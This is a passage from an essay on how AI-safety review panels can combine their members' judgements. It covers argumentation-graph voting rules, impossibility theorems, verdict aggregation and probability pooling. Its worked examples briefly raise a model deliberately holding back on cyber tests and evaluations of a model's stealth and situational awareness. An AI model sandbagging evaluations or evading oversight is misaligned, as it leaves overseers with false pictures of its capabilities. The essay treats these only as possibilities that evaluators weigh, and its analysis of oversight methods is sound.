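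This can happen under any quota below unanimity. On a panel of ten with a quota of six, suppose five assessors share Assessor 3's view, one shares Assessor 1's, one shares Assessor 2's, and three accept only that A attacks C. C's attack on B and B's attack on A each get six votes, but D's attack on C gets only five. Under nomination, Assessors 1 and 2 could produce the cycle by themselves if nobody proposed D's attack.

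Chen and Endriss extend the theorem to claims that belong to every extension, not just one. Their proof uses the same cycle, but the version for stable sets needs a separate argument. A graph with an isolated cycle of three attacks has no stable set, so every claim trivially belongs to all of its stable sets.

### When assessors have different answers

Unanimity would avoid the cycle in this example, but it fails in another way. Suppose a second panel considers the same four statements, and all its members agree that C attacks B. Assessors 1 and 2 answer that the access log has no record of the contractors, while Assessor 3 says the contractors had a discontinued version. Nobody accepts both answers, and nobody thinks that B attacks A. Under unanimity, the panel keeps the objection and drops both answers, so it can't accept that the filter works.

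A majority vote would have kept the answer about the log. But if six assessors split evenly between the two answers, each answer gets three votes and falls short of a quota of four. If the list of statements were longer and each of the six had a different answer, each answer would get only one vote, and even a quota of two would lose the claim.

The claim is even easier to lose if some assessors see no objection to it. Suppose Assessor 1 answers the objection with the log, Assessor 2 answers it with the discontinued version, and Assessor 3 thinks the contractors' success is no reason to doubt the filter. With a quota of two, the objection passes but each answer fails with one vote, so B is no longer acceptable. Essentially the same pattern makes every quota above one unsafe for admissible sets.

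A quota of one (nomination) would save every answer but is vulnerable to cycles. Requiring unanimity prevents the cycle in the example but leaves the panel vulnerable to split answers. Quotas in between can fail in both ways. A veto rule fails whenever two veto holders have different answers to the same objection, because each blocks the other's answer.

### Why only a dictatorship is left

The proof uses a method that Ulle Endriss and Umberto Grandi developed for combining graphs of any kind. They start with some arrows that everyone accepts, add a few disputed ones, and check which combinations of the disputed arrows give the graph the desired property.

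A property is "implicative" if there are three disputed arrows, a₁, a₂ and a₃, such that the graph has the property unless it contains a₁ and a₂ without a₃. In the example with the cycle, everyone accepts that A attacks C, and the disputed arrows are:

- a₁: C attacks B
- a₂: B attacks A
- a₃: D attacks C

B is acceptable in seven of the eight possible combinations. If a₁ is missing, B has no attacker. If a₁ is present but a₂ is missing, the access log answers the objection and nothing attacks the log. If all three are present, D keeps B acceptable. B is unacceptable only when a₁ and a₂ are present and a₃ is missing.

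A property is "disjunctive" if the graph has it exactly when at least one of two disputed arrows is present. In the example with split answers, everyone accepts that C attacks B, and the disputed arrows are A's attack on C and D's attack on C. B is acceptable as long as the graph contains at least one of these two attacks.

If a rule is independent and neutral, the decision on an arrow depends only on who accepts it, and the same groups of assessors can get any arrow into the panel's graph. Chen and Endriss call these groups winning coalitions. Under majority voting on a panel of three, the winning coalitions are the three pairs and the whole panel.

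Suppose that a rule is also unanimous and grounded, and that it always preserves a property that is both implicative and disjunctive. Three things follow:

1. The whole panel is a winning coalition, because the rule is unanimous. The empty group is not, because the rule is grounded.
2. The overlap of two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. Let exactly the members of one coalition accept a₁, exactly the members of the other accept a₂, and only the people in both accept a₃. Nobody accepts a₁ and a₂ without a₃, so every assessor's graph has the property. The panel keeps a₁ and a₂, so it must also keep a₃ or it will lose the property. The people who accepted a₃ must therefore be a winning coalition.
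3. For any group, either the group or the rest of the panel is a winning coalition. Let the group accept one of the two arrows in the disjunctive example, and let everyone else accept the other. Every assessor's graph has the property, so the panel has to keep at least one of the arrows.

Mathematicians call a family of groups with these features an ultrafilter. On a finite panel, the winning coalitions in an ultrafilter are exactly the groups that include one particular person. By repeated use of step 2, the overlap of all the winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition, so by step 1 it has at least one member. By step 3, either this member is a winning coalition by herself or everyone else is one without her. It can't be everyone else, because she belongs to every winning coalition, so she wins alone. Any larger group that includes her must also win, because otherwise the rest of the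 panel would be a winning coalition without her. The panel therefore keeps an arrow if and only if she accepts it, which makes her a dictator.

Step 2 fails under majority voting. In the filter example, Assessors 1 and 3 can pass C's attack on B, and Assessors 2 and 3 can pass B's attack on A, but Assessor 3 can't pass D's answer without another assessor's vote. Step 3 fails under unanimity, because if the panel splits over which answer to give, neither side can pass its answer.

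Kenneth Arrow's work on combining people's rankings of several options inspired Endriss and Grandi's method. The cycle in the filter example resembles the Condorcet paradox, in which majorities prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Treating some attacks differently

Neutrality is the condition a safety panel might most easily give up, such as by requiring more votes for attacks on test evidence than for other attacks. The conference version of the theorem, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, assumed neutrality, so it left open whether such a rule could preserve acceptability. Chen and Endriss later ruled this out for four or more statements by showing that any unanimous, grounded and independent rule that preserves acceptability must be neutral.

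Suppose a group can make the panel accept an attack of X on Y. Let every assessor accept that Y attacks Z and Z attacks X, and let only the group's members also accept that X attacks Y and W attacks X. Every assessor can then accept Y, because those outside the group see no attack on it and those inside see W answer the attack from X. But the attack of X on Y completes a cycle in the panel's graph, so the panel loses Y unless it also keeps the attack of W on X. To guarantee that the panel keeps Y, the group must therefore be able to make it accept that attack too. Repeating this argument shows that a group that can make the panel accept one attack can make it accept any attack.

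This rules out a natural arrangement for a panel of specialists, in which the cyber expert alone decides on attacks concerning cyber evidence, the biology expert on those concerning biology, and so on. Such a rule is unanimous, grounded and independent but not a dictatorship, so it can lose a claim that every specialist accepts. Chen and Endriss also cite Li's related finding that letting experts decide alone on attacks in their own fields conflicts with basic efficiency requirements if the resulting graph must always have a stable set.

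The remaining condition is independence. A panel that drops it can consider several arrows together before deciding on any of them, and the theorem doesn't apply to rules that allow this.

### Three statements are enough when the graph has supports

When there are only three statements and no supports, the panel can do better by requiring more than half the votes. Chen and Endriss show that a claim in every assessor's grounded extension then stays in the panel's grounded extension. If another statement attacks the claim, only the third statement can provide the kind of answer that the grounded extension requires. Every assessor who accepts the objection must therefore accept the same answer, so the answer gets at least as many votes as the objection.

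Adding supports removes this safe case. Dickie proves that in Bipolar ABA with three or more statements, dictatorship is the only quota or veto rule that preserves acceptability. His theorem covers preferred, complete, set-stable, ideal and well-founded semantics. The well-founded extension consists of the statements that belong to every complete set. Lauren and colleagues had put the threshold at four statements. The later article by Dickie and colleagues also covers acceptability under quota and veto rules.

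Three statements about some outside testing show how a majority vote can fail:

- H: outside testers examined the model for a month.
- J: they found no weaknesses in that month.
- K: they found most of the model's weaknesses.

All three assessors agree that J supports H, because searching for a month and finding nothing entails searching for a month, but they disagree on the rest.

| | H supports K | J attacks K | J supports H | H attacks J |
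|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Assessor 2 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Assessor 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Majority | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |

Assessor 1 thinks a month is long enough to find most weaknesses. Assessor 2 disagrees and thinks that finding nothing would suggest a poor search. Assessor 3 agrees with both inferences but adds that a month of serious testing always finds something, so H is a reason to doubt J.

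Nobody disputes that the testers spent a month on the model, and H is acceptable in every assessor's graph. In the panel's graph, however, the vote means that anyone who accepts H must also accept K, which J attacks. The panel can't defend K, because the only answer to J was Assessor 3's, which failed with one vote. So the panel can't accept that the testing lasted a month. Unlike the filter example, this one doesn't depend on a cycle of attacks.

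Split answers can also cause trouble with three statements, as in the earlier dispute about whether an outside team had got past a model's safeguards.

Dickie's proof covers only quota and veto rules, not mixed rules or rules with separate quotas for attacks and supports. Chen and Endriss's theorem fills much of this gap, because a graph with only attacks is a bipolar graph in which nobody has proposed a support. If a unanimous, grounded and independent rule preserves acceptability in all bipolar graphs with at least four statements, it must also do so in those with only attacks, and the theorem then implies that one assessor controls every attack. Making it easier to raise an objection than to approve an inference therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

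### Agreement about a whole position

Assessors may agree on a complete position as well as on single claims. For example, they may all have the same grounded extension, which means they accept exactly the same statements under the most cautious test. Chen and Endriss obtained the following results for attack graphs. In these results, "only dictatorship" means that dictatorships are the only unanimous, grounded and independent rules that always preserve the property.

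| What the assessors' graphs have in common | Number of statements | Rules that always preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| The same grounded extension, or the same ideal extension | At least 4 | Only dictatorship |
| A particular complete, preferred or semi-stable set | At least 5 | Only dictatorship |
| A particular stable set | Any | Nomination does |
| Every preferred set is stable (coherence) | At least 4 | Only dictatorship |
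| A non-empty ideal extension | At least 4 | Only dictatorship |

A complete set is an admissible set that contains everything it defends. A semi-stable set is a complete set that, together with the statements it attacks, is as large as possible. The ideal extension is the largest admissible set contained in every preferred set, so it represents what all sides of the debate can accept.

A vote can change a whole position that the assessors share by adding a claim they all reject. Suppose two assessors both reject the claim that a model's safeguards are adequate, one because testers found a way past them and the other because nobody monitors them at night. Each accepts the other's fact but doesn't think it undermines the claim. If an attack needs two votes to enter the panel's graph, neither attack passes, and the panel accepts the claim along with both facts. Chen and Endriss give a similar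 but slightly more elaborate example, in which both assessors have the same grounded extension and the vote adds the one statement they both rejected.

Nomination preserves stable sets in attack graphs and set-stable sets in Bipolar ABA because it keeps every attack on the statements outside the set.

When a graph is coherent, assessors have no reason to dispute whether to judge it by its preferred, semi-stable or stable sets. In the filter example, every assessor's graph is coherent, but the vote gives the panel a graph that is not. Its only preferred set is {D}, which is not stable because D attacks none of the three statements in the cycle.

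Dickie shows that for bipolar graphs with three or more statements, neither unanimity nor any veto rule with at least two veto holders preserves preferred, complete, well-founded or ideal extensions. With five or more statements, quotas above half the panel don't preserve preferred extensions. He leaves lower quotas open, but the results for attack graphs again settle these cases when there are at least five statements, because a bipolar graph need not contain any supports.

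### What a veto can protect

Two properties are easier to preserve, because a rule can protect them by giving someone a veto without making her a dictator. The first is that the graph has no cycles of attacks. All six semantics then give the same single extension, so the assessors have no reason to argue about which one to use. The second is that the grounded extension, which is the set of statements the most cautious semantics accepts, is not empty. This requires at least one statement that nothing attacks.

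Chen and Endriss proved that if there are at least as many statements as assessors, any neutral and independent rule that always preserves either the absence of cycles or the existence of an unattacked statement must give at least one assessor a veto over every attack. The converse also holds, because the panel's graph then contains only attacks that the veto holder accepts. If her graph has no cycles, neither does the panel's, and any statement unattacked in her graph is also unattacked in the panel's.

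A majority vote can create a cycle of attacks even when no assessor's graph contains one. Suppose A attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A, and each of three assessors rejects a different one of these attacks. Each assessor's graph then has no cycle and includes a statement that nothing attacks. But every attack gets two votes, so the panel's graph contains the cycle. If these are the only statements, the panel's grounded extension is empty.

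The general proof uses a set of k attacks that a graph with the property can't contain in full, although it can contain any smaller selection of them. If the graph must be free of cycles, a cycle of k attacks is such a set. If some k winning coalitions had no member in common, each could accept a different attack in the set. No assessor would then accept all k attacks, but the panel would, and its graph would lose the property. So any k winning coalitions must share a member. If k is at least the number of assessors, all the winning coalitions must share a member. Their overlap can be found by starting with the whole panel and adding a coalition only when it removes somebody, which happens at most once per assessor, so at most k coalitions are needed. The member they all share has a veto, because no attack can pass without her.

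The counting argument used earlier for chains of supports also applies to cycles under quota rules. With k statements and n assessors, a quota of q prevents new cycles if q > n − n/k. Ten assessors considering four statements could use a quota of eight, and nobody would have a veto. With ten or more statements, they would need unanimity, which gives everyone a veto. Most safety cases contain far more statements than the panel has members, so preventing cycles this way would usually require unanimity.

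Unlike the theorem about acceptability, this one fails without neutrality. Chen and Endriss give the example of a rule that rejects every attack except one and decides that one by majority vote. The rule never creates a cycle and gives nobody a veto, but no panel would want to use it.

Dickie gives a corrected proof of the bipolar version, which uses the well-founded extension instead of the grounded one. Here too, some assessor must have a veto if there are at least as many statements as assessors.

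An assessor who can veto attacks has less power than a dictator, because she can't force through an attack that her colleagues reject. But her veto also protects less than a dictatorship would. If her own graph has some statement to accept, the panel will always have one too, but it may not be the one that everybody agreed on. In a safety case, her veto could block the answer to an objection as easily as the objection itself.

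### How often would this happen?

The theorem excludes any rule that fails on even one pattern of votes, and Chen and Endriss don't estimate how often such patterns occur.

A rough calculation for the filter examples gives the chance that a panel loses B. Three assessors vote by majority, form their views independently, and agree that A attacks C. If each is equally likely to hold any of the seven combinations of the disputed attacks that leave B acceptable, the panel loses B in 6 of 343 cases, or about 1.7%. If each is equally likely to hold any of the three views in the table, the chance is 22%. With those three views, the chance approaches 100% as the panel grows, because about two thirds of the assessors support each disputed link in the cycle and only one third support D's answer.

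When assessors split between answers, the chance that the panel loses the claim depends heavily on the quota. The table gives this chance, assuming that everyone accepts the objection and that each assessor is equally likely to accept only the answer about the log, only the answer about the discontinued version, or both.

| | More than half the votes | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of 3 | 0% | 44% |
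| Panel of 6 | 2.7% | 83% |

The calculation uses tiny graphs and assumes that assessors judge independently, so its numbers are not forecasts for a real panel. A full safety case has many more places where a cycle could form or an answer could split, which would tend to raise the chance that the panel loses at least one claim. Assessors who discuss the case before voting may come to accept each other's answers, which would lower that chance. But the calculation shows that rules can differ greatly in how often they fail, even when the theorem excludes them all. A panel that knew roughly how its members' views vary could still have good reason to prefer one quota to another.

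## Can the impossibility be avoided by combining verdicts or by another kind of rule?

The theorem about acceptability applies to panels that vote on arrows, decide each arrow separately and let their members disagree in any pattern. A panel could instead vote on verdicts, choose a whole graph at once, or limit what its members disagree about. Most research on these alternatives concerns graphs that contain only attacks.

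### Voting on verdicts

Suppose the assessors agree on the whole graph and differ only in which statements they accept. Each assessor labels every statement "accepted", "rejected" or "undecided". She must accept a statement if and only if she rejects everything that attacks it, and reject it if and only if she accepts at least one of its attackers. She leaves the rest undecided.

Assessors who agree on the graph can disagree about the labels only if some attacks form a cycle, as Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday (2017) point out in *Collective argumentation*, a survey of the field. Without a cycle, only one set of labels fits. The simplest cycle is two statements that attack each other, such as two rival explanations of the same fact.

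For example, three assessors might want to know the main reason for a model's low score on cyber tests. They consider four explanations. Only one can be the main reason, so each explanation attacks the other three.

| | The model lacks the skill | The testers made too little effort | The model held back | The scoring script had a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
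| Assessor 2 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Assessor 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Majority | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The majority's labels don't fit the graph, because the panel rejects every explanation without accepting anything that attacks it. Rahwan and Tohmé, in *Judgement Aggregation Over Conflicting Arguments*, found the same problem with a rule that gives each statement its most common label. One advantage of the rule is that it treats all assessors equally. Another is that an assessor who cares only about getting her own labels adopted on certain statements can't gain by misreporting her views.

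A different rule would not remove the problem. Rahwan and Tohmé prove that no rule can do all of the following: work for any combination of legitimate labels, treat all assessors equally, decide each statement only from the labels on that statement and by the same standard for every statement, adopt any complete set of labels that all assessors share, and always return labels that fit the graph.

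The four explanations show why this is so for a panel of three. All three assessors reject "the model lacks the skill", so the panel must reject it too. Each of the other three explanations has one assessor for it and two against, so the panel must give them all the same label. It can't accept them all, because they attack one another. But if it rejects them or leaves them undecided, it has accepted nothing that attacks "the model lacks the skill", and so has no ground for rejecting it.

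In *Aggregating Alternative Extensions of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Chen and Endriss study a simpler vote in which each assessor reports only the set of statements she accepts. The panel then accepts every statement that at least q assessors accept.

| Property of every assessor's set | Does a quota preserve it? |
|---|---|
| Conflict-free | Yes, any quota above half the panel |
| Answers every attack on its members | Yes, a quota of one |
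| Contains everything it defends | Yes, unanimity |
| Admissible, or complete | No quota does so for every graph |
| Preferred, or stable, when the graph has at least two such sets | None on a panel with an even number of members; on an odd panel, only a majority vote can, and only for some graphs |

A majority vote preserves conflict-freeness because any two majorities share at least one member. If the panel accepted two conflicting statements, that member would have accepted both. But an admissible set must also answer objections, which requires a low quota, so no single quota can guarantee both conflict-freeness and answers to objections. The exception is a graph in which each objection has at most one possible answer, where any quota above half the panel preserves admissible sets.

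A majority vote on verdicts can accept a claim without accepting any justification for it. In the earlier dispute about a filter, suppose three assessors agree that the contractors' success is an objection to the claim that the filter works, and that there are three possible answers to it. Each assessor accepts the filter claim and a different answer. The panel then accepts the claim unanimously but accepts none of the answers, since each has only one vote. A vote on arrows, by contrast, can lose a claim that everyone accepts.

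### Verdicts that every member can defend

In *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, Caminada and Pigozzi want a group decision to be consistent and also want each member to be able to defend it without arguing against her own beliefs. The panel's labels must therefore be compatible with hers. In *Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation*, Pigozzi defines labels as compatible when neither side accepts a statement the other rejects. They are still compatible if one side is undecided about a statement.

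Their most cautious method, the sceptical one, has two phases. The chair first provisionally labels each statement as accepted if everybody accepts it, rejected if everybody rejects it, and undecided otherwise. The chair then checks whether these labels can be justified. An accepted statement becomes undecided unless all its attackers are rejected, and a rejected one becomes undecided unless at least one of its attackers is accepted. Each change may remove the justification for another label, so the chair repeats the check until nothing changes.

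The result always fits the graph, never goes beyond what every member already believes, and leaves fewer statements undecided than any other result that meets these two conditions. Caminada and Pigozzi also define two methods, credulous and super-credulous, whose results are compatible with every member's view.

In the case of the low test score, the panel provisionally rejects "the model lacks the skill" and leaves the other explanations undecided. In the second phase it has to withdraw the rejection because it has accepted none of the other explanations. The panel ends up undecided about everything, although all three assessors are sure that the score doesn't show a lack of skill. A method designed to respect the members' views can therefore lose a verdict they all share.

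The number of people who hold each view also makes no difference under this method. If nine assessors accept one of two rival statements and the tenth accepts the other, the panel is undecided about both, just as if they had split five to five. Caminada and Pigozzi intend this, because they want to avoid committing anyone to a position she rejects. The drawback is that a single dissenter can prevent a decision.

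### Opposite answers from the same assessors

When assessors have different graphs, a panel can still vote on their verdicts, but the result may contradict a vote on their arrows. Bodanza and colleagues give an abstract example with three arguments. A safety panel could face the same problem with three pieces of evidence about a model's safeguards:

- The developer's tests, which seem to show that nobody can get past the safeguards.
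- An outside team's report that it got past them.
- A monitoring log that shows no breach.

The report conflicts with both the tests and the log. The assessors agree on this but disagree about which evidence is stronger. In each assessor's graph, the evidence they consider stronger in a conflict attacks the evidence they consider weaker.

| | Tests or report? | Report or log? | Evidence she accepts |
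|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Tests | Report | Tests and log |
| Assessor 2 | Report | Log | Tests and log |
| Assessor 3 | Report | Report | Report |
| Majority | Report | Report | Tests and log |

Assessor 1 thinks the report is stronger than the log, but that the tests discredit the report, so it can't count against the log. Assessor 2 reasons the same way with the log and the tests swapped. If the panel votes on verdicts, it rejects the report by two votes to one. If it votes on arrows, the report defeats both the tests and the log, so the panel accepts the report and rejects the other two. This is another case of the doctrinal paradox, with the arrows as the premises.

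Auday, whose results Bodanza and colleagues summarise, found that the two methods can also give different answers under unanimity, even with two assessors and two statements. Suppose one assessor thinks a failed test counts against the safeguards and the other doesn't. If the panel votes on arrows, it rejects the attack because only one assessor supports it, and so accepts that the safeguards work. If it votes on verdicts, it doesn't accept that claim, because only one assessor does. An agreement to "require unanimity" could therefore mean either of two rules with opposite effects.

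### Choosing the nearest graph

A panel could also choose a whole graph instead of voting on each arrow. Distance-based merging, which Coste-Marquis and colleagues introduced for argumentation graphs in 2007, selects the graph closest to those of the assessors. The usual distance between two graphs G and H is the number of arrows that appear in one but not the other, written d(G, H). If the assessors' graphs are G₁, …, Gₙ, the panel chooses the graph G that minimises

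d(G, G₁) + … + d(G, Gₙ).

If the panel can choose any graph, this rule usually amounts to a majority vote on each arrow, so it doesn't avoid deciding each arrow separately. Including an arrow adds one disagreement to the total for every assessor who rejects it, and leaving it out adds one for every assessor who accepts it. The total is therefore lowest when the panel follows the majority on every arrow. If the panel splits evenly over an arrow, including it and leaving it out give the same total.

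So the method doesn't rescue the filter claim in the earlier cycle example, where three assessors dispute three attacks. The table shows the number of differences between each possible panel graph and each assessor's graph.

| Panel's graph | From Assessor 1 | From Assessor 2 | From Assessor 3 | Total | Can the panel accept that the filter works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
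| Assessor 1's | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Assessor 2's | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Assessor 3's | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes |

The panel could recover the claim by considering only graphs in which it is acceptable. The assessors' own graphs would then tie for nearest, with four differences each. The claim that the filter works is acceptable in all three, so the panel could accept it without breaking the tie. But the panel would have to decide in advance which shared judgements to protect, and its decision on one attack would depend on the votes on other attacks. The search could also be very large, since three disputed attacks allow eight graphs but 30 allow more than a billion. Chen and Endriss note that distance-based rules tend to produce problems too hard to compute.

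Another version of the method gives more weight to the assessor who is furthest from the panel's verdict. It first makes the largest distance as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Suppose two assessors reject a pair of attacks and the third accepts both. A majority vote would drop both attacks, leaving the assessors at distances of 0, 0 and 2. This version keeps one attack, so that each assessor is at a distance of 1. That is a compromise, but the panel would keep an attack that most of its members reject, and would still need a way to choose which one.

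Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic, in *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks*, tested both versions, a voting rule, and three methods that weight each attack by its number of votes. They found one of the weighted methods the most convincing. It keeps only attacks with majority support. If that leaves the panel nothing to accept, it ignores the set of attacks with the lowest total weight whose removal gives the panel something to accept, then chooses among the resulting positions.

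In the filter example, this method's answer depends on the semantics. The majority's graph has no stable set, so if the panel uses stable sets, it has to ignore one of the two attacks in the cycle that have only two votes. It can accept the filter claim whichever one it ignores. But if the panel uses preferred sets, the method changes nothing, because the panel can already accept that the contractors had a discontinued version of the filter. Accepting that one statement is enough to stop the repair, even though the panel still can't accept the filter claim.

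None of the six methods that Delobelle and colleagues examined always preserves a claim that every assessor accepts. They concluded that no existing method seemed fully satisfactory, but also that some of the tests were too demanding. In particular, they doubted that a panel should always keep a conclusion its members share.

### Limiting the disagreement

A vote can go wrong in fewer ways if assessors settle some of their disagreements first. They could agree on every attack, for example, but the invented case about releasing a model showed that a vote on supports can still go wrong.

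Less agreement can be enough for votes on arrows and votes on verdicts to give the same result. Bodanza and colleagues list conditions that are jointly sufficient. There are at most three statements, none attacks itself, and no two attack each other. An odd number of assessors decide by majority, and they agree about which pairs of statements conflict and about the direction of at least one attack.

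In the example about the safeguards, only the last condition fails. Suppose the assessors discuss the tests and the outside report, and Assessor 1 now agrees that the report is stronger. Assessors 1 and 3 then accept the report, so both methods accept it. If all the assessors had decided that the tests were stronger, both methods would have rejected the report. But the limit of three statements rules out almost any real safety case.

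Value-based frameworks, which Trevor Bench-Capon pioneered, instead try to explain why people disagree about an attack. Each statement appeals to a value, such as fairness or public health. An assessor disregards an attack if she ranks the value of the attacked statement above that of the attacking statement. A panel can then combine its members' rankings to work out which attacks succeed.

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, give an example in which three experts discuss a ban on diesel cars. Their rankings of four values are combined with the Borda rule, which gives a value one point each time an expert ranks another value below it. Economic viability gets 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. The panel would therefore uphold the objection that a ban is unfair to tradespeople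 who can't afford new vehicles, because social fairness outranks environmental responsibility, the value behind the ban. One of the three experts ranks the two the other way round.

The same mathematics applies if assessors rank kinds of evidence. In the example about the safeguards, Assessor 1 ranks the tests first, the report second and the log third, while Assessor 2 ranks them in the reverse order. Assessor 3 ranks the report first. The report gets 4 points, more than the tests or the log can get, so the panel accepts it, as it did when it voted on arrows.

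In the example, the panel can't tell from Assessor 3's attacks whether she trusts the tests more than the log, because the two don't conflict. The tests finish second if she does, and the log finishes second otherwise. This order would matter if the panel later found a conflict between the tests and the log. Lisowski and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the rule for combining rankings, the result can depend on which of several possible rankings the panel attributes to a member.

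A vote on attacks can also produce a graph that no ranking explains. Suppose the tests and the log conflict too, and the assessors have these rankings:

- Assessor 1: tests, report, log
- Assessor 2: report, log, tests
- Assessor 3: log, tests, report

Majorities then think the tests defeat the report, the report defeats the log, and the log defeats the tests. The panel's judgements form a cycle even though every assessor has a coherent ranking. Lisowski and colleagues show that this kind of failure is unavoidable if the rule for combining attacks has certain natural properties. The Borda rule can't produce a cycle, but here it gives each kind of evidence 3 points, so the panel would need a tie-breaker.

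They propose a combined procedure for panels whose members submit attacks but not rankings. For each member, the panel works out a ranking that would explain that member's attacks. It then combines these rankings and uses the result to decide which attacks succeed, so there is always a ranking that explains the panel's graph.

This approach suits some safety disputes better than others. Assessors who disagree about whether a model's benefits justify its risks may well rank values differently. But an assessor who doubts that capture-the-flag exercises resemble real attacks is disputing a fact, which a ranking of values can't settle. Ranking kinds of evidence is also crude, because an assessor might trust outside testers more than the developer on one question and less on another.

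### Reasons or verdicts?

Coste-Marquis and colleagues favour combining graphs and call voting on verdicts "naive". They think such voting could make sense only if everybody started with the same arguments. They also think it throws away information, because once each person has decided what to accept, the attacks that led her there no longer affect the result. For a safety panel, those attacks are often the most useful part of the review, because the developer can see from them which objection succeeded and an outsider can check whether the decision follows from the panel's reasons.

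Delobelle and colleagues go further and argue that it can be right to overturn a unanimous verdict. In their example of split answers, three people all accept a statement that is under attack, but each has a different answer to the attack and rejects the other two answers. A majority vote on arrows rejects each answer two to one, so the group rejects a statement that every member accepts. Delobelle and colleagues find this natural because each answer might be one person's mistake. They add that the case is more striking with 100 people, where 99 reject each answer.

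Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the members also agree that the attack fails. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is right is then 14% with three answers and 99.4% with 100. Real assessors' errors are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, a panel can't conclude that an objection succeeds just because each answer to it is unpopular.

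Caminada and Pigozzi defend combining verdicts because members may have to justify the group's decision in public. Delobelle, Haret and others make a more practical case in a later paper. They argue that when several groups of experts debate the same topic, what matters is which arguments each group accepts together, not the structure of its internal debate. This approach could suit a regulator that receives reports from several evaluators, particularly if they can't publish all their evidence. But the regulator would then struggle to tell whether the evaluators agreed for compatible reasons.

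Bodanza and colleagues found little discussion of which approach is better and thought the question needed deeper philosophical work. A safety panel could use both and publish both votes, much as METR already records whether it agrees with a claim separately from whether it accepts the developer's reasoning. In the example from Delobelle and colleagues, the panel would report that all three members think the objection fails but no two agree on why. The developer would then know which answers it needs to support with better evidence.

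## How can degrees of confidence be combined?

The voting rules described so far work with definite answers, but many assessors would rather give a degree of confidence, as DeepMind's reviewers did for its stealth tests. A panel that collects degrees of confidence keeps more information about what its members think, but it then has to choose among several reasonable ways of combining them, which can give very different results.

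### Pooling probabilities

Suppose each assessor states the probability that a claim is true. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If the assessors give p₁, …, pₙ and have weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1, the panel's probability is

w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

Logarithmic pooling works with odds instead. The odds of a claim are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. The panel's odds are the product of the assessors' odds, each raised to the power of that assessor's weight:

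[p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ.

If two equally weighted assessors give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, linear pooling gives 0.70. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of their odds, 9 and 1. This gives odds of 3, which is a probability of 0.75.

The gap between the two pools grows when one assessor is nearly certain. If the more confident assessor gives 0.999, the linear pool is 0.75 but the logarithmic pool is 0.97. An assessor who gives a claim a probability of zero nearly has a veto in a logarithmic pool, because the result is then zero unless a colleague is completely certain of the claim, in which case it is undefined. In a linear pool of two, a zero and a 0.9 still give 0.45.

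Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling. Suppose both assessors in the original example learn of a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies her odds by four. The logarithmic pool is then 0.92 whether the panel combines the opinions before or after the update. The linear pool is 0.90 if the panel combines them before the update and 0.89 if it combines them after. The difference is small here, but it means that the result of linear pooling can depend on when the panel combines the opinions.

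Both pools lie between the lowest and highest opinions on the panel. If every assessor's confidence in a claim is above some threshold, the pooled confidence will be too, so pooling can't lose a shared judgement the way a vote on arrows can. But this holds only if the panel pools opinions about the claim itself rather than the premises behind it.

### Premises or conclusion?

The doctrinal paradox has a counterpart for probabilities. Suppose a developer's case succeeds only if its test results are sound and the tests represent real attacks. Two assessors regard these premises as independent, so each multiplies her probabilities for the two premises.

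| | Results are sound | Tests represent real attacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Assessor 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

A panel that averages the assessors' conclusions gets 0.09, the probability both assessors gave the case. If it first averages their probabilities for each premise, it gets 0.5 for each and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the case. Logarithmic pooling doesn't help, because it also gives 0.5 for each premise.

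The panel can't keep every average in the table and still treat the premises as independent. If each premise has a probability of 0.5 but both are true with a probability of only 0.09, learning that the results are sound should lower the probability that the tests are representative from 0.5 to 0.18, even though neither assessor sees any such connection between the premises.

The same procedure can make a panel less confident than its members when the argument is either-or. DeepMind claimed that its model lacked either stealth or situational awareness. Suppose one assessor is 0.9 confident that it lacks stealth and 0.1 confident that it lacks awareness, while the other has these figures reversed. Each is 0.91 confident that it lacks at least one of them. A panel that first averages their confidence in each premise is only 0.75 confident.

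Using degrees of confidence softens the paradox. In the invented case about releasing a model, suppose each assessor gives 0.9 to the two steps she accepts and 0.2 to the step she rejects. If the steps are independent, each assessor gives the whole argument a probability of 0.16. Averaging the steps first raises this to 0.30, which is too high but still well short of acceptance, whereas a majority vote accepted all three steps. With other numbers, averaging can still give the panel a probability above 0.5 when every assessor's own is below it. If one assessor gives two premises 1 and 0.49, and the other gives them 0.49 and 1, each gives the case a probability of 0.49, but the averaged premises give it 0.56.

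Weighting assessors by expertise widens the range. If Assessor 1 in the table is the expert on test results and Assessor 2 the expert on attacks, a panel that defers to each on her own subject gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If their expertise is reversed, it gets 0.01. A panel should therefore choose its weights, and what it will pool, before it sees the opinions. It can also easily calculate the result both ways. A large gap between the two figures would be a sign that its members doubt different premises.

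### Opinions that include uncertainty

An assessor might give a claim a probability of 0.5 because she has strong evidence on both sides, or because she has no evidence at all. Her colleagues would want to treat these opinions differently, but a pooling rule takes only the number as input.

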